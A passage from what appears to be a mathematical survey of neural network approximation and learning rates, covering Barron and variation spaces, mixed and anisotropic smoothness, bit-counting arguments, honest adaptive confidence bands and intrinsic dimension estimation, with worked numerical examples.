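The 1/2 in the exponent comes from random sampling, and the second term comes from stratifying the sample. A unit has D free parameters, D − 1 for its direction and one for its bias. Divide the set of parameters into N groups with a diameter of about N^(−1/D), and draw one unit from each group, so that only differences within groups contribute to the error. When k = 0, the units are step functions. Two steps whose thresholds differ by δ differ on a strip of volume about δ, so their root-mean-square difference is about √δ, which is N^(−1/(2D)) when δ is the diameter of a group. This gives the formula for k = 0, a rate that Makovoz found first. Units with larger k vary more smoothly with their parameters, which adds k/D to the exponent.

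For ReLU units, the exponent is 1.25 when D = 2 and 0.523 when D = 64. Doubling the number of units therefore divides the squared error by 5.7 when D = 2 and by 2.07 when D = 64. Plain sampling already divides it by 2, so the refinement helps very little in high dimension.

Siegel and Xu also determined the metric entropy. Specifying a function of variation norm at most 1 to accuracy ε takes about

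ε^(−2D/(D+2k+1))

bits. A Hölder class takes ε^(−D/s), and the two agree when s = (D + 2k + 1)/2. For ReLU units and D = 64, the functions of bounded variation norm therefore form a class as small as the functions with 33.5 derivatives. On this view a dimension-free rate only reflects a class that shrinks as D grows, a question that *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) takes up by counting bits.

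With N fixed features, the best error shrinks only as N^(−(2k+1)/(2D)), without the additional 1/2 in the exponent that adjustable units give. For ReLU units and D = 64, halving the error takes 3.8 times as many adjustable units but 7 × 10^12 times as many fixed features. This gap applies to kernel methods because they are linear in fixed features.

### Which functions belong

Functions in these classes need not be smooth in the classical sense. For example, a single ReLU unit has variation norm at most 1 in every dimension, although its slope jumps. Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, confirms that Barron functions can have far fewer than D/2 derivatives, but shows that they all have another kind of smoothness, defined by splitting a function into its radial and angular parts. Schavemaker argues that Barron's class does not defy the curse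 of dimensionality when smoothness is measured this way.

Smoothness alone guarantees that f belongs to these classes only if f has many derivatives. Barron showed that C is finite on any bounded region if f has continuous derivatives up to order ⌊D/2⌋ + 2, or 34 for D = 64. C can still be large, because the bound on it sums exponentially many partial derivatives. For the ReLU^k variation space, Mao, Siegel and Xu proved that k + (D+1)/2 square-integrable derivatives are enough, which is 33.5 for ReLU units (k = 1) and D = 64. Fewer can't suffice, because the class of functions with fewer square-integrable derivatives has larger entropy than the variation space and so can't fit inside it.

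Besov classes allow for functions that are rough only in small regions. Their index p says how to average the derivatives, and with p below 1 a large derivative on a small set counts for little. Li and Wang (2026), in *Sharp embeddings between quasi-Banach Besov spaces and shallow ReLU variation spaces*, proved that for p < 1 the exact threshold for belonging is a smoothness of

s = k + D/p.

A narrow bump shows why less smoothness is not enough. A bump of height 1 and width h has a k-th derivative of size h^(−k). Its variation norm is at least of that order, because the k-th derivative of a ReLU^k unit is bounded. Its Besov norm is about h^(D/p − s). If we rescale the bump to Besov norm 1, its variation norm is at least of order h^(s − D/p − k), which stays bounded as h shrinks only if s ≥ k + D/p. For D = 64, p = 1/2 and ReLU units, s must be at least 129.

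The condition is realistic in low dimension. Li and Wang apply it to the equation −Δu = 1 on the unit square with u = 0 on the boundary. The solution has a singular second derivative at each corner but still belongs to the ReLU variation space, so shallow networks approximate it with error N^(−5/4).

At exactly this threshold, shallow networks can do slightly better than on the whole variation space. Wang (2026), in *Sharp approximation rates for shallow ReLU neural networks on critical Besov classes*, found the optimal exponent for networks whose total output weight stays bounded as N grows. For ReLU units and D = 3, the exponent rises from 1, its value for the variation space, to 1.25 as p falls. For D = 64, it lies between 0.523 and 0.524, so the gain is negligible. Piecewise linear finite elements, which fit a linear function on each cell of a mesh, have an exponent of 2/D, or 0.031 for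 D = 64. Wang stresses that the comparison concerns the best possible approximations, not how hard they are to find.

### Learning Barron functions

The first sample-size bound for the class came from Barron, in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*. Balancing the approximation error C²/N against an estimation error of order (ND/n)·log n gives a squared error of order

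C·√(D·log(n)/n).

With the constant set to 1, C = 8 and D = 64, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 840 million examples. This is a lot for a function as simple as the Gaussian, but far fewer than the 10^34 examples for a Hölder class with s = 2.

The optimal rate for such functions is a recent result. Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, considered functions for which the integral of (1 + |ω|)^s · |f̂(ω)| is at most 1. They constructed deep ReLU networks with S nonzero parameters and depth of order (log S)² whose largest error anywhere on the cube is of order S^(−1/2 − s/D), up to logarithms. The empirical risk minimizer over such networks then has a squared error of order

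n^(−(D+2s)/(2D+2s)),

again up to logarithms, and no method can do better. This is Stone's rate for a Hölder class with smoothness D/2 + s. It is always faster than n^(−1/2), but for s = 1 and D = 64 the exponent is only 0.508.

As in the previous section, the logarithms determine whether the bound is useful in practice. For s = 1, D = 64 and bounded noise, the new bound contains a factor of (log n)^3.5. With its constant set to 1, the bound is about 10 for a million examples and falls below 1 only after about 1.8 billion. Barron's older bound with C = 1 is 0.03 for a million examples.

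### Mixed smoothness

A function f has mixed smoothness s if it can be differentiated s times in every variable at once. With two variables and s = 2, an ordinary smoothness class bounds the derivatives of total order 2. The mixed class also bounds the fourth-order derivative taken twice in x₁ and twice in x₂. If f is also zero on the boundary of the cube, it belongs to a Korobov space. For D = 64 variables and s = 2, the definition involves a derivative of order 128. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Some super-approximation rates of ReLU neural networks for Korobov functions*, point out that the space contains every function with sD ordinary derivatives and zero boundary values, as well as some functions with fewer derivatives.

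The benefit comes from sparse grids. We write f as a sum of products of tent functions, one tent per coordinate, where the tent in coordinate j has width of order 2^(−l_j). The coefficient of each product is a second difference of f in all variables at once. For s = 2, its size is about 4^(−(l₁+…+l_D)), which depends only on the sum of the levels. Products that are fine in every coordinate therefore contribute almost nothing, and we can drop all products whose levels add up to more than a cutoff. With ten levels, this reduces 1,046,529 grid points to 9,217 for D = 2, and about 10^192 points to 5 × 10^13 for D = 64. In general, M^D points become about M·(log M)^(D−1), so the dimension appears in the exponent of log M instead of the exponent of M.

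Networks can store the remaining coefficients by bit extraction. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions*, obtained an error of order

(NL)^(−2s) · (log N · log L)^((D−1)(2s+1))

for width N and depth L. Up to logarithms, the rate is the same as for a function of one variable. For learning, they obtained n^(−2s/(2s+1)), again up to powers of log n that grow with D.

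For D = 64, the logarithmic factors are far too large to ignore. With s = 2, N = 100 and L = 5, the first factor in the approximation bound is 1.6 × 10^(−11) and the second is about 10^274. A better proof can't remove all the logarithms, because Taiji Suzuki's lower bound for the broadest of these classes also contains a power of log n that grows with D. For s = 2 and D = 64, the lower bound is n^(−4/5)·(log n)^63, which only starts to fall when n exceeds 10^34. The constants are also large. Li and Zhang's explicit constant for s = 2 is about 10^984 when D = 64. Barron remarked in 1993 that the logarithmic factor makes such methods impractical from about ten dimensions.

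### Anisotropic smoothness

Anisotropic smoothness gives each variable its own smoothness s_j. What counts is the effective smoothness s̃, defined by

1/s̃ = 1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s_D.

The formula follows from letting the cells have different side lengths in different directions. For accuracy ε, a cell can have side ε^(1/s_j) in direction j, so it is longer in smoother directions. The number of cells is the product of the factors ε^(−1/s_j), which is ε^(−1/s̃). If every s_j equals s, then s̃ = s/D and the rate is the same as before.

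Yang and Fan proved an approximation error of order (NL)^(−2s̃). For learning, they proved a squared error of order n^(−2s̃/(2s̃+1)), up to a power of log n that does not grow with D. Both rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors. Choosing the network size requires knowing s̃ but not which variables are rough.

Suppose that two of 64 variables have smoothness 2 and the other 62 have smoothness 62. Then 1/s̃ = 2/2 + 62/62 = 2, so s̃ = 1/2 and the squared error falls like n^(−1/2). If all 64 variables had smoothness 2, it would fall like n^(−1/17). An accuracy of 0.1 takes 100 cells in the first case and 10^32 in the second. If the constants are 1, it takes 10^4 examples in the first case and 10^34 in the second.

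Setting the constants to 1 hides most of the difficulty here. Each cell covers 96% of the cube's side in each of the 62 smooth directions, so the accuracy that came from small cells before must now come from a polynomial of degree 61 in 62 variables. Such a polynomial can have almost 10^36 coefficients. Yang and Fan warn that the constant in their approximation bound may still grow exponentially with D.

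## Counting bits instead of parameters

ReLU networks with fixed width, growing depth and P parameters reach an error of order P^(−2s/D) on a Hölder class, while polynomials and splines reach only P^(−s/D). For s = D = 2, using a hundred times as many parameters divides the deep network's error by 10,000 and the polynomial's by 100. Some networks with specially designed activations can reach any accuracy at a fixed size. These theorems treat each parameter as a real number, which can hold an unlimited amount of information.

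### Any accuracy from three parameters

In *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Tong Mao and Jinchao Xu give an example for a function f of one variable between 0 and 1:

θ₁ · cos(θ₂ · cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)).

Here ⌊t⌋ is the largest whole number not above t. For every continuous f and every target accuracy, some choice of the three parameters achieves that accuracy. Let θ₃ be a large whole number K, so that ⌊Kx⌋ is the number k of the cell containing x, and let θ₁ be the largest value of |f|. The same θ₂ must then make cos(θ₂ · cos k) close to f(k/K)/θ₁ for every k. Such a θ₂ exists because the numbers cos 0, cos 1, …, cos K are linearly independent over the rationals, so by a theorem of Kronecker the angles θ₂ · cos k come arbitrarily close to every combination of angles as θ₂ grows.

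The digits of θ₂ store the information about f. Suppose there are ten cells, f lies between −1 and 1, and each value must be right to within 0.1. For a random θ₂, the output in one cell is within 0.1 of a target value near 0 with probability 0.064, so all ten cells are right with probability about 10^(−12). The first θ₂ that works is typically in the tens of billions and must be accurate to a few hundredths. Writing it down takes about 40 bits, or four per cell, while listing the ten values directly takes just over three bits per cell.

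Other fixed-size constructions hide the information in similar ways. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes an activation that equals the i-th polynomial of a fixed list on the interval from 2i to 2i + 1. A weight that shifts the input by 2i selects the i-th polynomial, so it serves as an index into the list. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) proves that the ordinary functions sin and arcsin are enough as activations. According to *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues later found a single activation for which width 36D(2D+1) and depth 11 suffice to approximate every continuous function.

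A fixed size can still be very large. That width is 297,216 for D = 64. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2026) constructs networks that also approximate the target function's first derivatives, with a width of at most 4^D · (5D² + 8D + 3). This bound is 624 for D = 2 and about 7 × 10^42 for D = 64.

The ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations lack this property. A network of fixed size that uses one of them can oscillate only a limited number of times along a line, whatever its weights. A sine wave can oscillate arbitrarily often if the weight on its input is large enough.

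### What continuous weights rule out

An approximation method with P parameters consists of an encoder, which assigns P weights to each function f, and a decoder, which turns the weights into a function. For a neural network, the decoder is the architecture. Without further restrictions, one parameter is enough to approximate any of these classes to any accuracy, because a single curve can pass arbitrarily close to every function in the class, and the parameter can be the position along the curve. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, required both the encoder and the decoder to be continuous. The worst-case error over a class of smoothness s is then at least a constant times P^(−s/D).

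The goal of the proof is to find a function f that the encoder can't distinguish from −f. We divide the cube into at least P + 1 cells of side about P^(−1/D) and put a bump in P + 1 of them. A bump this narrow can have a height of order P^(−s/D) and stay in the class. The candidates for f are sums of these bumps, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, with at least one multiplier equal to 1 or −1.

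With P = 1 there are two bumps, and the possible pairs of multipliers form the boundary of a square. Suppose the single weight θ(f) changes continuously as f moves around this boundary. Half a turn takes f to −f, so θ(f) − θ(−f) changes sign and must be zero for some f. The decoder then receives the same weight for f and −f and returns the same function for both, so its error for one of them is at least the height of a bump. For larger P, such a pair exists by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which states that a continuous map from the P-dimensional sphere to P numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points.

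The argument assumes only that the encoder is continuous, so the bound holds for any choice of architecture. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces* (Siegel, 2024) extended the bound to the remaining cases in which smoothness and error are measured by averages instead of maxima.

The weights of Yarotsky's 2016 network depend continuously on f, and the network comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. Networks with the doubled exponent exceed the limit, so their weights must jump as f varies. The jumps need not be large. Every weight in Nagler's networks is at most 1, but the weights store rounded values of f as digits. If f rises slightly past a rounding threshold, a digit changes, which in a base-3 encoding can move the weight by up to 1/3.

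Intermediate exponents are also possible. According to *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018), the exponent for a Lipschitz target in two variables is 1/2 when the weights depend continuously on the target. An exponent of 3/4 requires depth of order √P, or about 1,000 layers for a million parameters, and an exponent of 1 requires depth almost proportional to P. *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (2019) extends these results to every s and shows that no ReLU network can achieve an exponent above 2s/D.

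### Why the jumps matter in computation

When the weights jump, a small amount of noise in f can call for quite different weights. The survey by DeVore and colleagues adds that continuity is a weak requirement, because a continuous map can still magnify errors enormously. They propose a limit on the magnification. Suppose the weights are bounded by 1 and a change of δ in them changes the output by at most γδ. If such a network family approximates a class to within ε/3, the class has metric entropy of at most

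P · log₂(1 + 6γ/ε)

at accuracy ε. Each weight therefore accounts for at most log₂(1 + 6γ/ε) bits. With ε = 0.01, this is about 9 bits for γ = 1. For γ = 10^10, roughly the magnification through five layers of width 100, it is 42 bits. A single-precision number has only 24 significant bits. The doubled exponent thus depends on γ growing exponentially with depth.

Stable methods can still come within a factor of 3 of the best root-mean-square error possible with H bits, using 26H parameters and a magnification of at most 2. The proof covers the class with 2^H balls and maps their centres into a space of 26H dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. This method isn't practical, because it needs the list of centres.

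### Errors measured in bits

Mao and Xu start from the entropy limit. For functions with s derivatives, no method that stores its approximation in H bits can guarantee an error below order H^(−s/D), whether or not it uses a neural network. A lookup table of 2^H suitable functions reaches this limit.

To compare actual methods, they round the weights and count the bits each weight needs to keep the rounding error below the approximation error. This number is about log₂(γ/ε). For polynomials, finite elements, sparse grids and shallow networks, it grows only like log P. The table gives the resulting root-mean-square errors, without constants.

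| Method | Target class | Error with P parameters | Error with H bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | s derivatives | P^(−s/D) | (H/log H)^(−s/D) |
| Piecewise linear finite elements | 2 derivatives | P^(−2/D) | (H/log H)^(−2/D) |
| Sparse grids | Mixed smoothness 2 | P^(−2) · (log P)^(3D−3) | H^(−2) · (log H)^(3D−1) |
| Shallow ReLU networks | ReLU variation space | P^(−1/2−3/(2D)) | (H/log H)^(−1/2−3/(2D)) |
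| Shallow ReLU networks, fixed inner weights | (D+3)/2 derivatives | P^(−1/2−3/(2D)) | (H/log H)^(−1/2−3/(2D)) |
| Deep ReLU networks | s derivatives | P^(−2s/D) | H^(−2s/(3D)) |

In the last row, the deep network does worse than the polynomials. Its construction uses weights that grow exponentially with depth, so the logarithm of γ grows like P². Each of the P weights then needs about P² bits, for a total of about P³ bits.

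This row reflects the construction more than deep networks in general, and Mao and Xu acknowledge that a more refined construction may do better. Nagler's networks do better, reaching the entropy limit H^(−s/D) without a logarithmic factor. At fixed width, such a network has P weights of about P bits each, which accounts for the doubled exponent. Deep ReLU networks are therefore about as efficient as possible in bits, but their rate is no faster than that of other efficient encodings.

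### Trading network size against weight size

Since a network can store its bits in many short weights or a few long ones, one can ask how much width a larger weight replaces. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, answered this for s ≤ 1 and a single activation, which equals 2^t − 1 for negative t and a triangular wave between 0 and 1 for positive t. With fixed depth, width N of at least 2D + 3 and weights of size at most B, the best error is of order

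(N² · log(eNB))^(−s/D),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm and the error is an average over inputs. If each weight instead has q bits, the error is of order (N²q)^(−s/D). Halving the width thus costs four times as many bits per weight. Even q = 2, which allows only the weights −1, 0 and 1, gives N^(−2s/D).

At the other extreme, a network with at most 8D + 27 nonzero parameters can reach any accuracy ε, but the logarithm of its largest weight must grow like ε^(−D/s), so the number of digits in that weight, rather than the number of units, grows exponentially with D. With s = 1 and the constant set to 1, a network for D = 2 and ε = 0.01 has 43 parameters and a largest weight of e^10,000, which has 4,343 digits. For D = 64 and ε = 0.1, the largest weight would have more than 10^63 digits.

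Fixed-depth ReLU networks can't use longer weights to make up for having fewer parameters. Their error stays at order (N² log N)^(−s/D) even if the weights are unlimited, and extracting more bits from each weight requires more layers.

For learning from noisy examples, some limit on the weights is essential. Without one, the networks of Li and colleagues have infinite VC dimension at every size, so even the smallest can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points. With a limit, the best choices satisfy

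N² · log(eNB) = n^(D/(2s+D))

up to constants, and the empirical risk minimizer then reaches Stone's rate without a logarithmic factor. The theorem assumes that the density of the inputs is bounded. For a million examples, D = 2, s = 1 and constants of 1, the right-hand side is 1,000. Width 16 with weights up to 1 satisfies the condition, as does width 10 with weights up to about 800, or width 7 with weights up to about 4 × 10^7. All of them have the same guaranteed rate, so a smaller network with larger weights does not reduce the number of examples needed.

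### Small classes and adaptation

Mao and Xu also apply bit counting to dimension-free rates. Polynomials achieve the same exponent on the smoothness class that matches the ReLU variation space in entropy. For D = 64, functions in that smoothness class have 33.5 derivatives. Mao and Xu conclude that the rate comes from the small size of the class, not from any advantage of the architecture.

This conclusion correctly explains why such a rate is possible, but two classes of equal entropy can contain different functions. The variation space also contains functions with kinks, and methods with fixed features perform far worse than shallow networks on this space, however precisely they store their coefficients. Counting bits limits how well the best method can do on each class, but doesn't imply that every method reaches that limit.

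DeVore and colleagues had already suggested that the strength of networks may lie in handling non-traditional classes of functions. On this view, networks adapt to many classes at once, while a classical method suits only the class it was designed for.

For smoothness alone, the argument is weak. The same space of polynomials achieves P^(−s/D) for every s, so nobody has to know s in advance. Adaptive finite elements refine their mesh wherever the error is large. Some classical methods do have a limit. Piecewise linear elements can't improve on P^(−2/D) however smooth the target is, while the rate for shallow ReLU networks with fixed inner weights keeps improving with smoothness up to (D+3)/2 derivatives. But those networks are linear in fixed features, so this advantage doesn't come from adjusting inner weights.

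The argument is stronger when the structure has an unknown orientation. Suppose f depends on x only through one weighted sum of its 64 coordinates. A shallow network can align all its units with that direction, while a fixed grid has to cover all directions. Storing the direction takes only about 425 bits, for 64 coordinates between −1 and 1, each accurate to 0.01. If the direction were known, a classical method would need only a one-dimensional grid. Otherwise, it would have to try about 2^425, or 10^128, candidate directions. Bit counts leave out the computation this search requires, and so do theorems about the empirical risk minimizer.

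## Whether smoothness and dimension can be checked from data

The rates so far depend on s, D or a norm of the target function f, and in practice nobody knows s or the norm. Data can refute some guesses about them. If two noise-free examples lie 0.1 apart and their values differ by 0.5, f can't be Lipschitz with constant 1. But no finite set of examples can confirm that f is smooth. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through all of them, and so does the same polynomial with an arbitrarily rough spike added between two examples.

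A learner can reach the best rate for the true smoothness s without knowing s, which is called adaptation. In general, though, it cannot compute from the data a valid error bound as small as that rate allows, which is called certification.

### Adapting to unknown smoothness

The simplest method is to train networks on half of the examples, doubling the size each time, and keep the one with the smallest error on the held-out half. One of the sizes is within a factor of two of the best size for the true s. Choosing among M networks adds a squared error of order log(M)/n. With 20 sizes and n = 10,000 this is 0.0003, compared with 0.002 from Stone's rate for s = D = 2. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression without Design Smoothness*, choose among wavelet estimators in this way and prove that the result reaches the rate for the unknown smoothness.

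Oleg Lepski's 1990 rule needs no held-out data. Suppose we predict f at a point by averaging its k nearest examples. A larger k averages away more noise but includes examples from further away, where f may be different. Lepski's rule takes the largest k whose estimate agrees, up to noise, with the estimates for all smaller k. For example, let the noise variance be 1 and let the averages over 25, 100, 400 and 1,600 neighbours be 0.52, 0.47, 0.50 and 0.85, with standard errors of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The first three agree, but the fourth differs from the third by 0.35, seven times the third's standard error, so the rule picks k = 400. Without using the smoothness s, the rule stops about where the error from distant examples overtakes the noise, which is the balance that gives the optimal rate.

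*Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (Banerjee and Sarkar, 2026) applies such a rule to networks. For each query point, the method trains a network on only the k nearest examples. If f has smoothness s ≤ 1 near that point and the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface, the squared error there is of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithms. The method uses neither s nor d. It adapts to d because the distance to the k-th neighbour is about (k/n)^(1/d). Lepski and Vladimir Spokoiny proved in 1997 that adapting at a single point always adds a logarithmic factor to the error.

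In one test, Banerjee and Sarkar used 1,000 examples of a function that oscillates rapidly near 0 and slowly elsewhere. Local networks with k fixed at 5 had a median squared error of 0.003, compared with 0.023 for a network with 16 hidden units trained on all 1,000. The network trained on all the examples was small, and the local method needs a separate training run for every prediction.

A Bayesian method can adapt to unknown smoothness without changing the architecture. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) uses a fixed architecture and gives the weights a heavy-tailed prior distribution, which favours small weights but allows a few large ones. The estimate then reaches the convergence rate for the true smoothness.

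### Why an honest band can't be narrow

A confidence band for an unknown function f is a lower and an upper curve computed from the data. It is honest at level 95% over a class of functions if, for every f in the class, it contains the whole graph of f with probability at least 95% once the sample size passes a threshold that doesn't depend on f. It is adaptive if it is about as narrow for smooth functions as a band designed only for them. Mark Low proved in 1997 that no band is both honest over a class of rough functions and adaptive to the smoother functions inside it.

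*On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) explains this through hypothesis testing. The argument is easiest to follow in an extreme case with one input variable, a million evenly spread examples and noise of variance 1. The smooth class contains only constant functions, and the rough class contains all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. If we knew that f was constant, averaging all the values would give a 95% band 0.004 wide.

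1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 50 cells of width 0.02. Let f_m be zero except for a triangular bump of height 0.01 in cell m. Its slope is 1, so f_m belongs to the rough class.
2. Each cell contains about 20,000 examples. The best statistic for detecting a bump in a known cell shifts by only 0.8 standard deviations when the bump is there. The cell is unknown, and the largest of 50 such statistics is typically 2.2 standard deviations above zero from noise alone.
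3. Every test of "f is zero" against "f is one of the f_m" must therefore fail often. Hoffmann and Nickl bound the error by averaging the likelihood ratio over all the bumps. In this example, the probability of a false alarm and the worst-case probability of a miss add up to at least 0.93.
4. A narrow honest band would give a better test, which reports a bump if the band contains one of the f_m. If f is f_m, the band misses it with probability at most 0.05. If f is zero, the band contains zero with probability at least 0.95, and it can't also contain an f_m unless it is at least 0.01 wide somewhere.
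5. So 0.05 + 0.05 + the probability of a width of 0.01 or more is at least 0.93. Even when f is constant, the band is at least 0.01 wide with probability 0.83 or more.

As n grows, an honest band becomes wider relative to the band we could use if we knew that f was constant. The width of the honest band falls only like (log n/n)^(1/3), while the width of the band for a constant f falls like n^(−1/2). In general, for one variable and a rough class of smoothness r, an honest band must have width of order (log n/n)^(r/(2r+1)), however smooth f is. Hoffmann and Nickl worked with probability densities, and *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) proves the corresponding result for regression.

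Hoffmann and Nickl also showed that adaptive honest bands exist once we exclude the rough functions within about this distance of the smooth class. The excluded set shrinks as n grows, and any rough f eventually leaves it. We can therefore build an adaptive band that is valid for every fixed f once n is large enough. But the required n depends on the unknown f, so we can't know whether we have reached it. Hoffmann and Nickl call such bands "dishonest".

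### What self-similarity adds

The bumps cause trouble because they are invisible at coarse scales and rough at fine ones. Self-similarity rules out functions with such bumps. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (Bull, 2011) requires the detail of f in every range of scales to be at least a fraction ε of the largest size that its smoothness class allows. One can then measure the error of a coarse approximation, where data are plentiful, and use it to bound the error at finer scales. For example, with s = 1, ε = 0.5 and other constants equal to 1, an error of 0.05 on cells of side 0.1 implies an error of at most 0.01 on cells of side 0.01.

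Giné and Nickl (2010), in *Confidence bands in density estimation*, had built honest adaptive bands under a stronger version of this condition, which they argued holds for generic functions. Bull proved that the condition also holds with probability one for a function with random details at every scale, whose sizes are drawn uniformly up to the largest allowed. This is weak evidence about targets that arise in practice, because the random draw already assumes detail at every scale. Bull also showed that the condition cannot be much weaker, because honest adaptive bands become impossible if the scales with detail may lie even slightly further apart.

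The constant ε must also be assumed, because it can't be determined from data. Armstrong (2018) proved in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* that the width of any adaptive band must grow like ε^(−1/(2s+1)) as ε shrinks. For s = 1, choosing an ε ten times smaller to be safe makes the band 2.2 times as wide. The extra width remains even if f satisfies the condition with a much larger ε.

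### Certifying the average error

A band has to hold at every input, which is more than many applications need. A trained network's average squared error on held-out examples estimates the noise variance plus the network's mean squared distance from f. Up to sampling error, it is therefore an upper bound on that distance, however smooth f is. If the noise variance is known to be 1, we can subtract it and, with 10,000 held-out examples, estimate a small distance with a standard error of about 0.014, whether D is 2 or 64. This checks one network on one distribution of inputs, but it doesn't establish s, so we can't use it to predict how much more data would help.

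The subtraction fails for yes-or-no outcomes. If Y equals 1 with probability f(x), the noise variance is f(1 − f), which depends on the unknown f. For this case, Aronow and Lopatto obtain honest bounds on the root-mean-square error that adapt to every smoothness between s and 2s. The factor of two arises because a test can separate rough functions from smoother ones only at distances above n^(−2s/(4s+D)), which is also the estimation rate for smoothness 2s. Adapting over a wider range again requires excluding some rough functions. For s = 2, D = 64, a million examples and constants of 1, the testing distance is 0.46. A function of smoothness 8 could be estimated to within 0.25, but no honest bound over the full class can confirm that accuracy.

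### Lipschitz constants and Barron norms

Smoothness classes also bound the size of the derivatives, and for s = 1 this bound is the Lipschitz constant. The steepest slope between two noise-free examples is a lower bound on it. In 64 dimensions, though, even a million examples lie far apart, so they contain no information about slopes over short distances. With noise, even the lower bound fails, because two examples 0.001 apart with noise of variance 1 have an apparent slope of order 1,000 even if f is constant. Hoffmann and Nickl conclude that the derivative bound can't be reliably estimated without further assumptions, and Armstrong found that not knowing it leads to the same factor of ε^(−1/(2s+1)) even when s is known.

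A trained network's weights are all known, so the difficulty in finding its Lipschitz constant is computational. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector gives an upper bound, but it can be very loose. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has Lipschitz constant 1, while the product for its two weight matrices is √2·√2 = 2. Applying |x| ten times in a row still gives |x|, but the product rises to 1,024. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers.

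The network's Lipschitz constant also need not resemble that of the target. A network that fits noisy examples exactly can be steep where f is flat, and a network with a limit on its slope will smooth over spikes in f that are steeper than the limit. Banerjee and Sarkar fix such a limit in advance as part of their method, so it isn't an estimate of how steep f is.

The Barron norm C weights each wave in f by its frequency, so it is even more sensitive to fine detail. Adding a wave of height 0.001 and frequency one million to f changes no value by more than 0.001 but can add 1,000 to C. Noisy data therefore can't give an upper bound on C. For a shallow ReLU network, an easily computed upper bound on the related variation norm is the sum over units of the absolute output weight times the length of the inner weight vector. Units that cancel inflate this sum, since 100·ReLU(x) − 100·ReLU(x) adds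 200 to it and nothing to the function. Like the Lipschitz constant, the sum describes the trained network rather than f.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension

If the inputs lie on a set of dimension d, d can replace D in the rates, as the next section explains. Since d depends only on the inputs, one can estimate it from unlabelled examples.

The usual estimators of intrinsic dimension d compare distances to nearest neighbours, because the number of examples within distance r of a point grows like r^d. Let T₁ and T₂ be the distances from a point to its first and second neighbours. If the examples are spread evenly nearby, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius T₂, so T₂/T₁ exceeds u with probability u^(−d). The mean of log(T₂/T₁) is then 1/d, so a mean of 0.1 suggests 10 dimensions. The TwoNN method uses this ratio, and the maximum likelihood estimator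 (MLE) extends the idea to more neighbours. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) uses the MLE with 20 neighbours for images because earlier work had found it more reliable than TwoNN.

Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, instead average −log(log(T₂/T₁)), which has mean log d + 0.577 and is less affected by extreme ratios. Their method, L2N2, corrects for sample size using simulated Gaussian data. The table gives average errors on 24 artificial surfaces with 1 to 70 dimensions, and estimates for a 6-dimensional sphere in 11-dimensional space from 2,500 noisy points.

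| Estimator | Error, 625 points | Error, 5,000 points | Sphere, no noise | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2N2 | 13.0% | 9.3% | 6.10 | 6.16 | 8.48 |
| MLE | 22.3% | 11.7% | 5.89 | 5.92 | 8.04 |
| TwoNN | 13.5% | 10.2% | 5.85 | 8.58 | 10.23 |

Noise raises the estimates because it fills all 11 dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1, the nearest of 2,500 points is typically about 0.37 away, so noise of 0.1 per coordinate matters but noise of 0.01 should not. TwoNN's estimate of 8.58 is therefore odd, especially since L2N2 uses the same two distances. Ong and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from an earlier survey, which may have used a different set-up.

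The estimates tend to be too low in high dimension, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that this bias grows drastically with the true dimension. The median of T₂/T₁ is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2 and only 1.011 for d = 64, so small departures from even spacing distort the estimate. More data helps slowly, because halving the distance between neighbours takes 2^d times as many points.

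Published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of image datasets are far below the number of pixels. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) found this for the MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs with several estimators. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimated between 26 and 43 dimensions for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values. It also checked the method on images from generative networks, whose true dimension is at most the number of random inputs.

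Under these rates with s = 2, halving the squared error takes about 180 times as many examples if d = 26 and about 3,400 times as many if d = 43.

Ong and colleagues compared estimates of MNIST's dimension, which range from 13 to 31 depending on the digit and the method. They also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was 21% higher when they compressed images to the number of dimensions estimated by TwoNN than when they used the larger L2N2 estimate. Using even more dimensions brought no further improvement. These results suggest that TwoNN's estimates were too low.

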